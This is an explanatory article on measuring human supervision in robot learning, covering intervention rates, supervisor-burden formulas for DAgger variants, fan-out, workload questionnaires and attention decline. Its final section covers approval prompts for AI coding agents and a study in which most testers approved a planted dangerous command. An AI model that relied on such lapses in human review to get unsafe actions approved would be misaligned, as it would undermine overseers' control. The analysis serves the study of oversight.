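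A third possibility is that the operator lets failures happen. In the peg task, an operator who rescues a stuck arm by steering for 30 timesteps of a 100-timestep episode records an intervention fraction of 30%. An operator who does nothing until the episode fails at the 175-timestep limit records 0%, a perfect score.

The method with the lower intervention rate does not always produce the better policy. Zhao and colleagues trained a robot to plug in a phone charger, starting from a policy that already succeeded in 90% of trials. With DAgger, the operator controlled 7.8% of timesteps, but training made the policy worse, lowering its success rate to 63.3%. With BEE, the operator controlled 12.2% of timesteps and the resulting policy succeeded in every trial.

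Zhao and colleagues warn that these rates are "not directly comparable across methods". BEE began with about 20 episodes of human corrections collected in advance, while DAgger used those episodes online. BEE's training episodes on this task also covered only the final, delicate phase. The same number of corrections makes up a larger share of a short phase than of a whole episode, so the rates can be compared fairly only if they share a denominator.

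Lin and colleagues report a milder case from five tasks on a real robot arm. Adding a component called FA-RL to HIL-SERL reduced the average intervention rate from 34.3% to 24.6%, but average success fell from 81% to 77%. The four-point drop may be chance, but the policy did not improve even though the intervention rate fell by more than a quarter. With their full system, UniIntervene, the rate fell to 14.6% and success rose to 88%, but a program that does some of the correcting can lower the human intervention rate even if the policy needs just as much help.

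A very high rate is easier to interpret. When Zhao and colleagues trained HIL-SERL and another method, SiLRI, on two tasks that were too long for the available training, the operator had to keep control more than 90% of the time, and neither method succeeded in any test.

Researchers can separate the explanations by rerunning the original policy at the end of training, with the same operator and the same starting positions. If the operator now takes over less often than on the first day, the operator's behaviour has changed. The check works best if the operator doesn't know which policy is running.

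Another approach is to fix the rule for taking over. In a simulated driving experiment, Peng and colleagues replaced the person with a trained expert program, which took control whenever the learner's action was sufficiently improbable under the expert's own policy. PVP4Real needed less intervention than the earlier methods it was compared with, and fatigue can't explain the difference because the program doesn't tire. But the rule measures how closely the learner resembles the expert, so a good driver with a different style would still trigger takeovers. The expert itself reached its destination only about 80% of the time.

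### Which episodes to count

Researchers also have to decide whether failed episodes belong in the calculation. Either choice can mislead. Suppose an operator supervises ten episodes. Eight succeed, each lasting 100 timesteps with 10 under human control. The other two fail, in one of two ways:

| What happened in the two failures | Pooled share, all episodes | Pooled share, successes only |
|---|---|---|
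| The operator steered for 60 of 100 timesteps each time, without success | 20% | 10% |
| The operator let the robot run to a 175-timestep limit | 7% | 10% |

Counting all episodes favors operators who let failures run. The abandoned episodes add timesteps to the denominator but none under human control to the numerator, so the human share falls from 10% to 7%.

Counting only successes avoids that problem but leaves out the work spent on failed rescues. In the first row, 120 of the operator's 200 timesteps of steering are not counted. It also excludes the hardest starting positions if those are where rescues fail. The size of the error can change during training. If early policies produce more failed rescues, leaving those rescues out lowers the early figures most and makes the later improvement look smaller than it was.

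In the I3L operator study, each person supplied 25 successful episodes per round, and the researchers excluded failed attempts. The reported shares therefore describe steering only in successful episodes, and an operator who needed 35 attempts to get 25 successes could look the same as one who needed 26. The effect may often be small, since failures are uncommon when someone is ready to help, as in the *Mulligan* experiments. Reporting the number of failed attempts and the human timesteps spent on them would show how large it is.

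### Disengagement reports from self-driving cars

California provides a public example of these difficulties. Under the state's earlier testing rules, companies that tested self-driving cars with a safety driver had to report "disengagements" each year, meaning occasions when the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety. The reports also gave the distance driven, so anyone could calculate miles per disengagement and rank the companies.

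Such a ranking is hard to trust. If one company drives 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads with 5 disengagements and another drives 10,000 miles in a city centre with 20, the first gets 2,000 miles per disengagement and the second 500. Nobody can tell from these figures which car would do better on the same streets. The companies may also give their drivers different instructions, and each company has to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company that cares about its ranking also has a reason to tell drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is dangerous.

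California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in spring 2026. According to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*, they modernise data reporting and require companies to report more about collisions and miles travelled. Some provisions take effect later than others. Collision figures depend less than intervention counts on a driver's judgement about when to step in, although an alert safety driver still prevents some collisions.

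The rules also require companies to test with a safety driver, and then without one, before they apply to operate commercially. Once nobody is at the wheel, the number of driver takeovers is zero regardless of how well the car drives. People may still help remotely, and the new rules set standards for remote drivers and assistants. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* describes a separate state senate bill that would limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor at a time.

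## Adding the cost of taking over: supervisor burden

A safety driver can take over a test car quickly because they are already in the driver's seat. Someone supervising a robot arm may be writing a report at another desk when the robot requests help. They may need a minute to reach the controls and see what has gone wrong, and then have to find their place in the report again afterwards. Intervention counts and intervention fractions leave out the time spent switching. If the supervisor controls the arm for two timesteps, the record shows only one intervention and two timesteps.

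The equipment can add its own delay. In *HELP* (2026), a system for training groups of robots with remote operators, a takeover signal makes the software discard the robot's outdated actions. The robot then waits on standby until the operator's virtual-reality stream has synchronised.

### The burden formula

In the LazyDAgger paper, Hoque and colleagues combine the cost of switching and the cost of steering in one quantity, the supervisor burden:

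B = L × C + D

C is the expected number of context switches in an episode, counting both the switch to the person and the switch back. D is the expected number of actions the person takes. L is the latency, the time one switch takes. All times are in timesteps.

The paper's example compares two ways of giving the same amount of help, where L is the number of timesteps each switch takes. If a person takes over ten times for two actions each, they make 20 switches and 20 actions, so the burden is 20L + 20. If they take over twice for ten actions each, they make 4 switches and 20 actions, so the burden is 4L + 20. The intervention fraction is the same in both cases. If the person is already at the controls and L is 1, the burdens are 40 and 24 timesteps. If they have to walk across the room and L is 30, the burdens are 620 and 140 timesteps.

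Hoque and colleagues define the goal of training as matching the person's behaviour as closely as possible while keeping B below a limit the supervisor chooses. LazyDAgger is designed to lower B by making takeovers rarer and longer, but it doesn't enforce the limit directly.

### How LazyDAgger lengthens interventions

SafeDAgger gives the person control whenever its classifier predicts that their action and the policy's would differ by more than a threshold, β_H. Researchers typically set β_H so that about 20% of the states in the initial demonstrations count as unsafe. When the predicted difference hovers around β_H, control can pass back and forth every few timesteps.

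Once the person is steering, the software can measure the difference instead of predicting it. LazyDAgger returns control only when the measured difference falls below a second threshold, β_R, which is normally lower than β_H. Suppose β_H is 0.10 and β_R is 0.01. A predicted difference of 0.12 triggers a takeover. The person keeps control as the measured difference falls to 0.08 and then 0.03, and hands over only when it drops below 0.01, say to 0.005. The gap between the thresholds helps prevent rapid switching, as it does in a thermostat that turns heating on at 18°C and off at 20°C.

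During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the person's actions, so that the policy receives corrections from a wider range of states. Hoque and colleagues tested versions without the noise and versions that went back to using the classifier's predictions to decide when to return control. Removing the noise lowered performance on all three simulated tasks. Going back to the classifier lowered it on two and made little difference on the third.

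Longer takeovers usually mean more human actions, so D tends to rise as C falls. Whether the total burden goes down depends on L.

### Cutoff latency

Suppose method A needs fewer switches than method B but more human actions. A has the lower burden when

L × C_A + D_A < L × C_B + D_B

which rearranges to

L > (D_A − D_B) / (C_B − C_A)

The right-hand side is the cutoff latency, L\*. Method A burdens the supervisor less than method B if a switch takes longer than L\*, and more if it takes less time.

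Hoque and colleagues calculated L\* for a real robot that had to smooth a crumpled piece of fabric, align its corners and fold it into a triangle. The policy had learned from 20 demonstrations and did not change during the test. When the robot requested help, a person clicked on a camera image to choose where it should grip the fabric and which way it should pull. Over ten trials, SafeDAgger's rule led to 53 switches and 34 human actions, and LazyDAgger's to 21 switches and 43 human actions. The cutoff latency is therefore

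L\* = (43 − 34) / (53 − 21) = 9/32 ≈ 0.28

LazyDAgger burdens the supervisor less than SafeDAgger if a switch takes more than about a quarter as long as one human action. Almost any real switch would, since each action here is a complete pick-and-pull movement. LazyDAgger also completed the fold in 8 of the 10 trials, against 2 for SafeDAgger. With L = 1, the burden would be 64 timesteps for LazyDAgger and 87 for SafeDAgger, or 8 and 43.5 timesteps per successful fold.

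In this experiment, Hoque and colleagues set β_R equal to β_H, which removed the gap between the two thresholds, and added no noise. The improvement therefore came from comparing the policy with the person's actual actions.

The simulated results are more mixed. Three of the tasks involve making a simulated body run or walk.

| Task | Reduction in switches compared with SafeDAgger | Cutoff latency (timesteps per switch) |
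|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 79% | 0.0 |
| Walker2D | 56% | 4.3 |
| Ant | 46% | 7.6 |

A cutoff of 0.0 means that LazyDAgger burdens the supervisor less than SafeDAgger however short the switch. On the Ant task, it does so only if a switch takes longer than 7.6 timesteps. For a fourth simulated task, smoothing fabric, the cutoff was 1.5. SafeDAgger needed far fewer human actions on Ant, but its policy also performed worse than that of every other method tested. The cutoff compares how much of the supervisor's time each method takes and doesn't measure the quality of the resulting policy.

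These cutoffs are hard to compare across tasks because timesteps differ in length. A latency of 7.6 timesteps is about 1.5 seconds at five actions per second and about 0.25 seconds at thirty. A program acted as the supervisor in the simulated tasks, so L was hypothetical.

B also does not include the supervisor's work while the thresholds are being tuned. Hoque and colleagues chose LazyDAgger's thresholds by trial and error and had to rerun the experiment for each new setting, which they acknowledge creates unnecessary work for the supervisor. If the supervisor is a real person, several trial runs could easily take more time than the better thresholds later save.

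### ThriftyDAgger: novelty, risk and a budget

ThriftyDAgger removes most of this tuning. It sets its novelty and risk thresholds automatically from the supervisor's budget, α, which is the desired share of timesteps with requests for help.

Hoque and colleagues trained five neural networks for the novelty test. The novelty score is the variance of the actions the networks propose, averaged over the components of the action.

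The risk score is close to an ordinary probability of failure because discounting is slight. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a success 175 timesteps away still counts for about 0.98.

The novelty and risk tests detect different problems. Every demonstration includes lowering the ring onto the peg, so the networks may agree on what to do, but the movement has to be precise and the policy may still fail. The risk test could detect this problem, but the novelty test would not. The risk estimate is unreliable in states unlike anything in the training data, so novelty alone is enough to trigger a request.

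Each threshold is a percentile of the scores in states the robot has already visited. With α = 0.01, a state triggers a request if its novelty or its risk is above the 99th percentile. The software recalculates the thresholds after every episode. Because either test can trigger a request, the total request rate can exceed the budget. On the peg-insertion task, the rates were 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk.

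Control can return to the robot only when its risk is below the median for the states it has visited. This is a strict condition, so takeovers tend to be long. The budget limits how often takeovers start, but not how long they last. In the peg experiment, with a budget of 1%, the person was in control for 4,153 of the 10,000 training timesteps, or about 42%.

The ThriftyDAgger paper also writes the burden formula differently:

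B = C × (L + I)

Here C counts only switches from the robot to the person, L is the latency of both switches added together, and I is the average number of human actions in a takeover. Since C × I is the total number of human actions, this formula gives the same burden as LazyDAgger's, provided that every takeover ends with a switch back. But L is twice as large here, so a latency of 5 timesteps per switch in LazyDAgger's formula is 10 per takeover in this one, and LazyDAgger's cutoff of 7.6 on the Ant task would become 15.2.

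### What the peg-insertion results imply

Hoque and colleagues trained a policy with each method for 10,000 timesteps, starting from the same 30 demonstrations. A person helped through a keyboard during training. The researchers then tested each policy 100 times without help. The first two columns of figures are averages over successful training episodes, and the burden is calculated from them.

| Method | Takeovers per episode | Human actions per episode | Burden per episode | Successes without help |
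|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 3.89L + 19.8 | 24 of 100 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 1.46L + 13.2 | 48 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 1.49L + 20.3, plus watching | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 0.88L + 43.6 | 73 of 100 |

ThriftyDAgger had the fewest takeovers but by far the most human actions. Its cutoff latency against LazyDAgger is (43.6 − 13.2) / (1.46 − 0.88), or about 52 timesteps per takeover. Against SafeDAgger, it is (43.6 − 19.8) / (3.89 − 0.88), or about 8. Hoque and colleagues published the averages used here, but not the cutoffs themselves. The cutoffs are imprecise because the number of takeovers varied a lot between episodes. If the true difference between ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger were 0.4 takeovers per episode instead of 0.58, the cutoff would be 76.

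People in the paper's user study took about two seconds per action on the same task. At that pace, 52 timesteps take about 104 seconds and 8 timesteps take about 16. ThriftyDAgger would therefore burden a supervisor less than LazyDAgger if each takeover required walking to another room, but probably not if it only required turning to another screen.

The averages also leave out failed episodes. Hoque and colleagues excluded them so that episodes running to the time limit would not distort the figures, but a person still has to help in those episodes. Their appendix gives totals for the whole training run. After subtracting the 2,687 demonstration timesteps that all the methods shared, the burdens are:

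| Method | Burden over 10,000 training timesteps | Successful training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334L + 1,540 | 48 of 73 |
| LazyDAgger | 82L + 996 | 37 of 67 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84L + 4,153 | 76 of 86 |

On these totals, ThriftyDAgger does not burden the supervisor less than LazyDAgger at any latency, because it had slightly more takeovers and four times as many human actions. It completed about twice as many episodes in the same number of timesteps, so it could have fewer takeovers per successful episode despite having more overall. Its cutoff against SafeDAgger changes much less, from about 8 to about 10.

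The totals are the better guide for a team deciding how to train a robot, because the team has to supply a person for the failed episodes too. A simulated block-stacking task shows the same reversal. ThriftyDAgger's cutoff against LazyDAgger is 20 timesteps when calculated from successful episodes, but over the whole run ThriftyDAgger needed more takeovers than LazyDAgger (153 versus 85) and more human actions.

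This doesn't make LazyDAgger the better choice on the peg task, because its policy succeeded only 48 times in 100, while ThriftyDAgger's succeeded 73 times with about 3,160 more human timesteps. LazyDAgger might have caught up with the same amount of extra help, but the experiment can't show this because it stopped every method after the same total number of robot and human timesteps. An effort-performance curve for each method would settle the question. More human data is not enough by itself, since behaviour cloning succeeded only 24 times in 100 even with 15 extra demonstrations, which added about 1,300 human timesteps.

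### How long does a switch really take?

Every comparison above depends on L, which Hoque and colleagues did not measure. Their simulator paused for a key press whenever the person had control, so the operator could study the scene for half a minute before the first action and the record would still show a single timestep. Hoque's 2024 thesis keeps the same formula and also leaves the reader to supply L.

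The best measurements come from research on partly automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take back control when the car requests it. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One analysis it cites, of 520 cases from earlier studies, found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Reports from four car manufacturers, covering 1,143 real takeovers, give an average of 1.14 seconds.

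At two seconds per action, 2.72 seconds is less than one and a half timesteps on the peg task, and 19.79 seconds is about ten. With latencies like these, LazyDAgger would burden the supervisor much less than ThriftyDAgger. But a driver is already sitting at the controls, and takeover time ends with the first input, which may come before the driver fully understands the situation. Takeover time also excludes the switch back. The latency is probably longer for a robot operator with other work to do, but how much longer is unknown.

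Takeover time also varies with the person and the situation. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers were slower than younger ones in one study but not in another. Drivers also tend to take longer when the car gives them more time to respond, so takeover time depends partly on how the system makes its request.

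Liang and colleagues note that the distribution of takeover latency is usually skewed, with a minority of drivers taking much longer than average. The skew has little effect on the total burden, because multiplying the average latency by the number of switches still gives the right total. But it matters a great deal for a car that cannot stop and wait, because a single slow takeover could cause a crash.

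The design of the controls also matters. Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, had eight pairs of people steer a drone and a ground robot through a simulated nuclear plant. They finished in 292.8 seconds on average when both people sat together and could see both robots' cameras, and in 385.1 seconds when each could see only their own robot's camera. These times cover a whole mission, so they do not give a value for L, but they suggest that operators work faster when they can easily see what is going on.

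A constant L may also be unfair to methods with frequent requests. If SafeDAgger returns control and requests it again three seconds later, the person is still at the keyboard and remembers where the ring was, so the second takeover is probably much less of a burden than the first. ThriftyDAgger makes requests less often, so the person is more likely to be absorbed in something else when one comes. Using the same L for both would then exaggerate SafeDAgger's burden.

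Researchers could avoid this problem by recording the time of each request and the time of the first corrective action. If ℓₖ is the measured delay in takeover k and dₖ is the time spent steering, the burden is the sum of (ℓₖ + dₖ) over all takeovers. The time needed to get back to other work is harder to observe and would need a separate test.

### Newer measures and methods

Some recent work keeps the two parts of the burden separate. *AURA* (2026), a system for robots that navigate city streets with human help, reports the percentage of time under human control and the number of takeovers per unit of time. Its main results assume that takeovers happen instantly. But a reader who knows the latency can combine the two figures:

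share of the operator's time = share under human control + L × takeovers per second

Here L is in seconds and covers both switches. If a person controls the robot 10% of the time, takes over once a minute and loses six seconds to switching each time, supervision takes 20% of their time. Reporting the fraction of time in control and the takeover rate is more useful than reporting a single burden with a guessed L, because each team can put in its own latency.

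*AURA* also includes results for takeovers lasting one, two or three seconds. Lengthening takeovers made them less frequent, because each one covered moments that would otherwise have triggered another, but it increased total human time. This is the same trade-off as in LazyDAgger, in a different setting.

ThriftyDAgger is still a standard example of a robot-gated method, as in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) argues that such methods ask too much of the supervisor, who has to specify an intervention rate in advance. It also finds that requests based on disagreement between networks often fail to match human judgement. In a simulated driving test, a disagreement-based rule missed the danger when the car in front turned suddenly, but requested help on a curve the policy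 could already handle.

AIM, the method from Cai and colleagues, learns to predict when a person would step in. It trains a scoring function to give −1 to the person's own actions and +1 to proposed actions that differ too much from them, and requests help when the score is high. As the policy comes to resemble the person, high scores and requests become rarer. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in human takeover cost and learning efficiency. Calculating supervisor burden from that result would require separate figures for takeovers and human actions, because reducing mainly actions helps most when L is small, while reducing takeovers helps most when L is large. AIM also begins with human-gated training, during which someone has to watch the policy all the time.

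### Late takeovers and time spent watching

In the burden formula, a slow takeover adds only the time it takes. But if the robot keeps moving in the meantime, the delay can also make the correction less useful for training. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the person takes over just before it would crash, the policy learns how to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not how to stay on the path. The robot will probably veer off again, and the person will have to take over again.

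Zhu and colleagues found that policies trained on delayed interventions performed worse overall than policies trained on prompt ones. Delays also arose naturally when a real person supervised, because the person sometimes reacted too late and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the policy would recover. L and C are therefore not independent when the task can't pause. Higher latency adds to the burden of each takeover and may also increase the number of takeovers needed. Their proposed method makes better use of late corrections, but the person has to indicate afterwards how late each one was, which takes some more of their time.

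The formula also has no term for watching, which makes it unreliable for comparing robot-gated methods with human-gated ones. Hoque and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger with HG-DAgger on a real surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs. Over 1,500 timesteps of training, again leaving out the demonstrations, ThriftyDAgger's burden was 27L + 347 and HG-DAgger's was 31L + 301. HG-DAgger therefore has the lower burden by this formula whenever the latency L is below 11.5 timesteps per takeover. But its operator also had to watch during the 1,199 timesteps when the robot was in control. If watching for one timestep were even 4% as burdensome as steering for one, ThriftyDAgger would have the lower burden at any latency.

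## Time spent watching, and mental workload

Suppose an operator supervises a peg-insertion robot for an hour and takes over once, for 30 seconds. The intervention fraction is below 1% and the supervisor burden is tiny. But if the robot cannot request help, the operator has to watch for the whole hour and can do nothing else, even if they never intervene. To account for that time, researchers need to know how long a person can safely look away.

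### Neglect time, attention demand and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced a set of measures for this. A user gives a robot an instruction and then ignores it. The robot's effectiveness, such as its speed towards a goal, tends to fall the longer the user ignores it. Neglect time (NT) is how long it takes to fall below the minimum the user will accept. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time the person then spends on the robot, including the time spent working out what to do. Three other measures follow from these two:

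| Measure | Formula | If NT = 60 s and IE = 15 s |
|---|---|---|
| Robot attention demand: the share of a person's time that one robot takes up | RAD = IE / (IE + NT) | 15/75 = 0.2 |
| Free time: the share that is left | FT = 1 − RAD | 0.8 |
| Fan-out: how many such robots one person can operate | FO = 1/RAD = (IE + NT) / IE | 5 |

In the example, the person spends 15 seconds of every 75 on the robot. The other 60 seconds are enough for four more robots.

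In human-gated training, only the operator will notice when the robot goes wrong, so there is no safe neglect time (NT). With NT = 0, the attention demand is IE/IE = 1 and the fan-out is 1. The formula does not include the number of interventions, so the demand is the same whether the operator takes over once or forty times an hour.

The gap between interventions is an unreliable measure of neglect time because the operator may spend it watching the robot. If an operator steers for 15 seconds and then watches the policy run for 60, the training record looks the same as in the example above. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, avoid this confusion by separately defining activity time as how long a robot makes progress after an instruction. A robot that a wary user watches closely is active but not neglected.

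With robot-gated methods such as ThriftyDAgger, the neglect time is meant to last until the next request.

### Why five robots may be too many

A fan-out of 5 is optimistic for several reasons. One is that 60 seconds is an average. If the robot is equally likely to go wrong at any moment, it will do so within the first 15 seconds about 22% of the time. Someone who wanted to keep the chance of a failure while looking away below 1% could look away for only 0.6 seconds. The risk hardly matters for a robot that stops and waits when it meets an obstacle, but it is serious for one that might knock the ring off the table.

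The formula also leaves out queues. Five robots that each need 15 seconds of help in every 75 would keep the person busy all the time only if they needed help one after another. In practice, some will need help at the same moment. If the time a robot works alone and the time it takes to help it both follow exponential distributions, and a robot stands still until the person has finished helping it, a standard queueing calculation gives an average of 3.2 robots working, 0.8 receiving help and 1.0 waiting.

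Even without queues, the answer depends on whether a robot keeps working while the person deals with it. Olsen and Wood write fan-out as

FO = AT / IT, where AT = O × IT + NT

Here AT is activity time, IT is interaction time and O is the share of interaction time during which the robot is also active. O is 1 for a car, which keeps moving while the driver steers, and 0 for a factory robot that stands still while someone sets it up. In the example, O = 1 gives a fan-out of 75/15 = 5, as before, but O = 0 gives 60/15 = 4. With perfect timing, the person could still look after five robots when O = 0, but one of them would always be standing still.

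Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots, because the person has to decide which one to help and remember what it was doing. If this raised the interaction time from 15 to 20 seconds, the fan-out would fall from 5 to 4.

Olsen and Wood tested their equation with simulated robots searching a maze. Eight people raced each other for cash prizes. Each had 18 robots, more than they could realistically use, and the researchers took the average number of active robots as the fan-out. It was 1.46 for robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.11 for robots that could plan a path around nearby ones. The researchers offered prizes because some participants in earlier sessions had made little effort, which lowered their fan-out. Fan-out therefore depends on the person's motivation as well as on the robot.

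How long users leave a robot alone also depends on how much they trust it. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user, by giving each robot a random goal and timing it until it stopped making progress. This consistently overestimated how long real users left the robots alone. Users stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead, and they set short goals when they didn't trust a robot to solve small problems.

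Fan-out can rise without more work getting done. Slowing the simplest robots to a third of their top speed raised fan-out from 0.89 to 2.54, because a slow robot takes longer to reach an obstacle. But multiplying the number of active robots by their speed gives about 8.0 for the fast robots and 7.6 for the slow ones, so the slow robots covered roughly as much ground in total as the fast ones.

### ThriftyDAgger's user study

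One way to estimate people's free time is to give them a side task. Olsen and Goodrich suggest tasks such as mental arithmetic or reading email. If people get more of the side task done while the robot performs as well as before, the robot must need less of their attention.

Hoque and colleagues used this approach to test ThriftyDAgger. Ten people aged 18 to 37, some with no knowledge of robotics or AI, each supervised three simulated robots on the peg-insertion task. With the robot-gated methods, they played Concentration, a game of finding matching pairs among face-down cards, until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. They then switched screens and steered that robot, then any others in the queue, before going back to the game. Each person tried all four methods in random order, for 350 timesteps per method. The figures below are averages per person.

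| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Task successes | Pairs found | Idle time per robot (timesteps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | No card game | Not reported |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

With ThriftyDAgger, people completed 80% more insertions and found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger. They spent 58% of their time steering the three robots, or about 19% per robot, which would imply a fan-out of about 5. But even with three robots, each was idle for 7% of the session, so five would probably have caused much longer queues.

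HG-DAgger has no side-task score because participants in that condition were not given cards and were told to watch all three robots continuously. Without the card-game scores, HG-DAgger and LazyDAgger would look almost identical, with about ten interventions and 5.1 successes each, but participants using LazyDAgger also found about 21 pairs of cards.

The clock times show the same pattern. With ThriftyDAgger, people steered for 365 of 626 seconds and found 33 pairs of cards in the other 261. With HG-DAgger, they steered for 533 of 793 seconds and watched robots for the other 260. HG-DAgger therefore took up more than twice as much of their attention (793 seconds against 365), although part of the difference arose because the computer needed longer to display three robots at once.

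The study does not show how much attention HG-DAgger requires, because the instructions left participants no free time. Some people might have found a few pairs while glancing at the robots, though they would probably have completed fewer insertions. A fairer comparison would offer the cards in every condition and pay participants for both insertions and pairs, so they could decide how closely to watch.

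The number of pairs also combines how much free time people had with how well they used it. For each minute not spent steering, people found about 7.6 pairs with ThriftyDAgger and between 6.4 and 6.5 with the other two robot-gated methods. Most of ThriftyDAgger's advantage therefore came from leaving people more time to play. SafeDAgger interrupted people more than twice as often as LazyDAgger, but people found pairs at almost the same rate with both. These rates are rough, since they are calculated from the averages of ten people, but they give no sign that the extra interruptions slowed play.

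Converting a score of 33 pairs into a share of a person's full attention would also require knowing how many pairs the same people would find with no robots to supervise. A different side task might have given a different result. Concentration is a memory game, so an interruption probably hurts performance more than it would in a task like sorting screws.

### Asking people about their workload

Clock time counts a minute of anxious watching the same as a minute of easy steering. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed in the 1980s, is meant to capture the difference. After a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and higher numbers mean a heavier load, so a performance score of 100 means failure.

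In the full version, people also go through all 15 pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The weight of a scale is the number of times they chose it, and the overall score is

workload = Σ (weight × rating) / 15

Someone who has watched a robot for an hour might give ratings of 80, 10, 30, 20, 50 and 70, in the order above, for a plain average of 43. If the weights are 5, 0, 2, 1, 3 and 4, the weighted score is 61, because this person weighted mental demand and frustration most heavily. Many researchers skip the weights, so two published scores are not always comparable.

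Hoque and colleagues used only two of the scales, mental demand and frustration, each rated from 1 to 5. Participants rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more mentally demanding and more frustrating than LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger. These ratings add information that the clock times don't provide. People steered only 8% longer with SafeDAgger than with LazyDAgger, but they found SafeDAgger more frustrating and felt that the robot kept requesting help in very similar situations.

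These ratings have weaknesses common in self-reports. Participants filled in the survey after trying all four methods, about 45 minutes of supervision in total, so they relied on memory and compared the methods with one another. SafeDAgger also had the fewest successes, and the failures may have frustrated people as much as the interruptions did. Two people may rate the same workload differently, and the ratings can't be converted into minutes. Self-reports are perhaps least reliable on attention, because someone whose mind has wandered may feel relaxed and report a low workload.

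It therefore helps to collect ratings and time together, as Xue, An and Yan did in *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*. College students supervised a simulated car while it learned to drive. The researchers counted every timestep of watching or steering as human involvement, so two human-gated methods, PVP and RLIF, involved the student for all 20,000 timesteps. AGSA, the researchers' own robot-gated method, did so for 7,900. Students rated the concentration required at 4.5 out of 5 for PVP, 4.7 for RLIF and 1.6 for AGSA, and their anxiety at 3.5, 4.3 and 2.0. Both time and ratings favor AGSA, although counting timesteps may understate the work it requires, because at each takeover its users also have to judge whether the request was justified and whether they steered better than last time.

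Counting watching as equal to steering is a choice. A more general formula is

effort = time steering + w × time watching

where w is the cost of a minute of watching relative to a minute of steering. Setting w to 0 gives the time under human control, and setting it to 1 gives the count that Xue and colleagues used. For HG-DAgger in the card-game study, the effort is 533 + 260w seconds. Researchers who report both times let readers choose their own w.

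### Attention over a long session

These measures count the last hour of a shift the same as the first, but the longer people monitor something, the less likely they are to notice rare but important events. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. According to *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026), the dominant explanation is resource theory, which holds that sustained attention gradually drains a person's mental resources even when the task is simple.

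Remote robot supervision shares many of these features. *Attune* (2026), which presents a tool for studying robot operators' attention, describes people who watch camera feeds from delivery or search-and-rescue robots for long periods, continuously or in response to alerts.

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a "lumberjack" effect, in which more automation improves routine performance but makes people much worse at monitoring for failures and reacting to them. If this applies to robot training, supervising well could get harder as the policy improves, and the final hours could be the hardest even though the intervention rate is lowest then.

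Checking that an operator is awake does not solve this. Train drivers have long had to hold down a pedal or press a button at intervals, but *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) explains that they can learn to do this automatically and keep doing it correctly when they are no longer fully aware of the situation. Planting failures at known times and recording how quickly people respond is more informative. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) uses this design with a simulated robot exploring tunnels to test whether more expert operators intervene closer to the moment of failure.

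Simulations can also include supervisor fatigue, but the results depend on what they treat as tiring. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates a person who warms up and then becomes less accurate as they handle more cases, while cases handled by the AI cause no fatigue. That assumption is reasonable for someone who is off duty between requests. In human-gated training, it would mean that an operator could watch for eight hours without tiring, as long as they never intervened.

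### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Companies that make AI coding agents can measure supervision on a much larger scale. Anthropic's Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked for approval before each of these actions, so its neglect time lasted only until the next request. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

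Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If only blocked actions count as interventions, the intervention rate was 3%, but users had to stop and respond to every prompt. If each response took five seconds (an invented figure), 100 prompts would take more than eight minutes and lead to three blocked actions. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they did object to some kinds of request.

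Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers to find out how well people review commands. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This looks like a vigilance decrement, but the evidence has weaknesses. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

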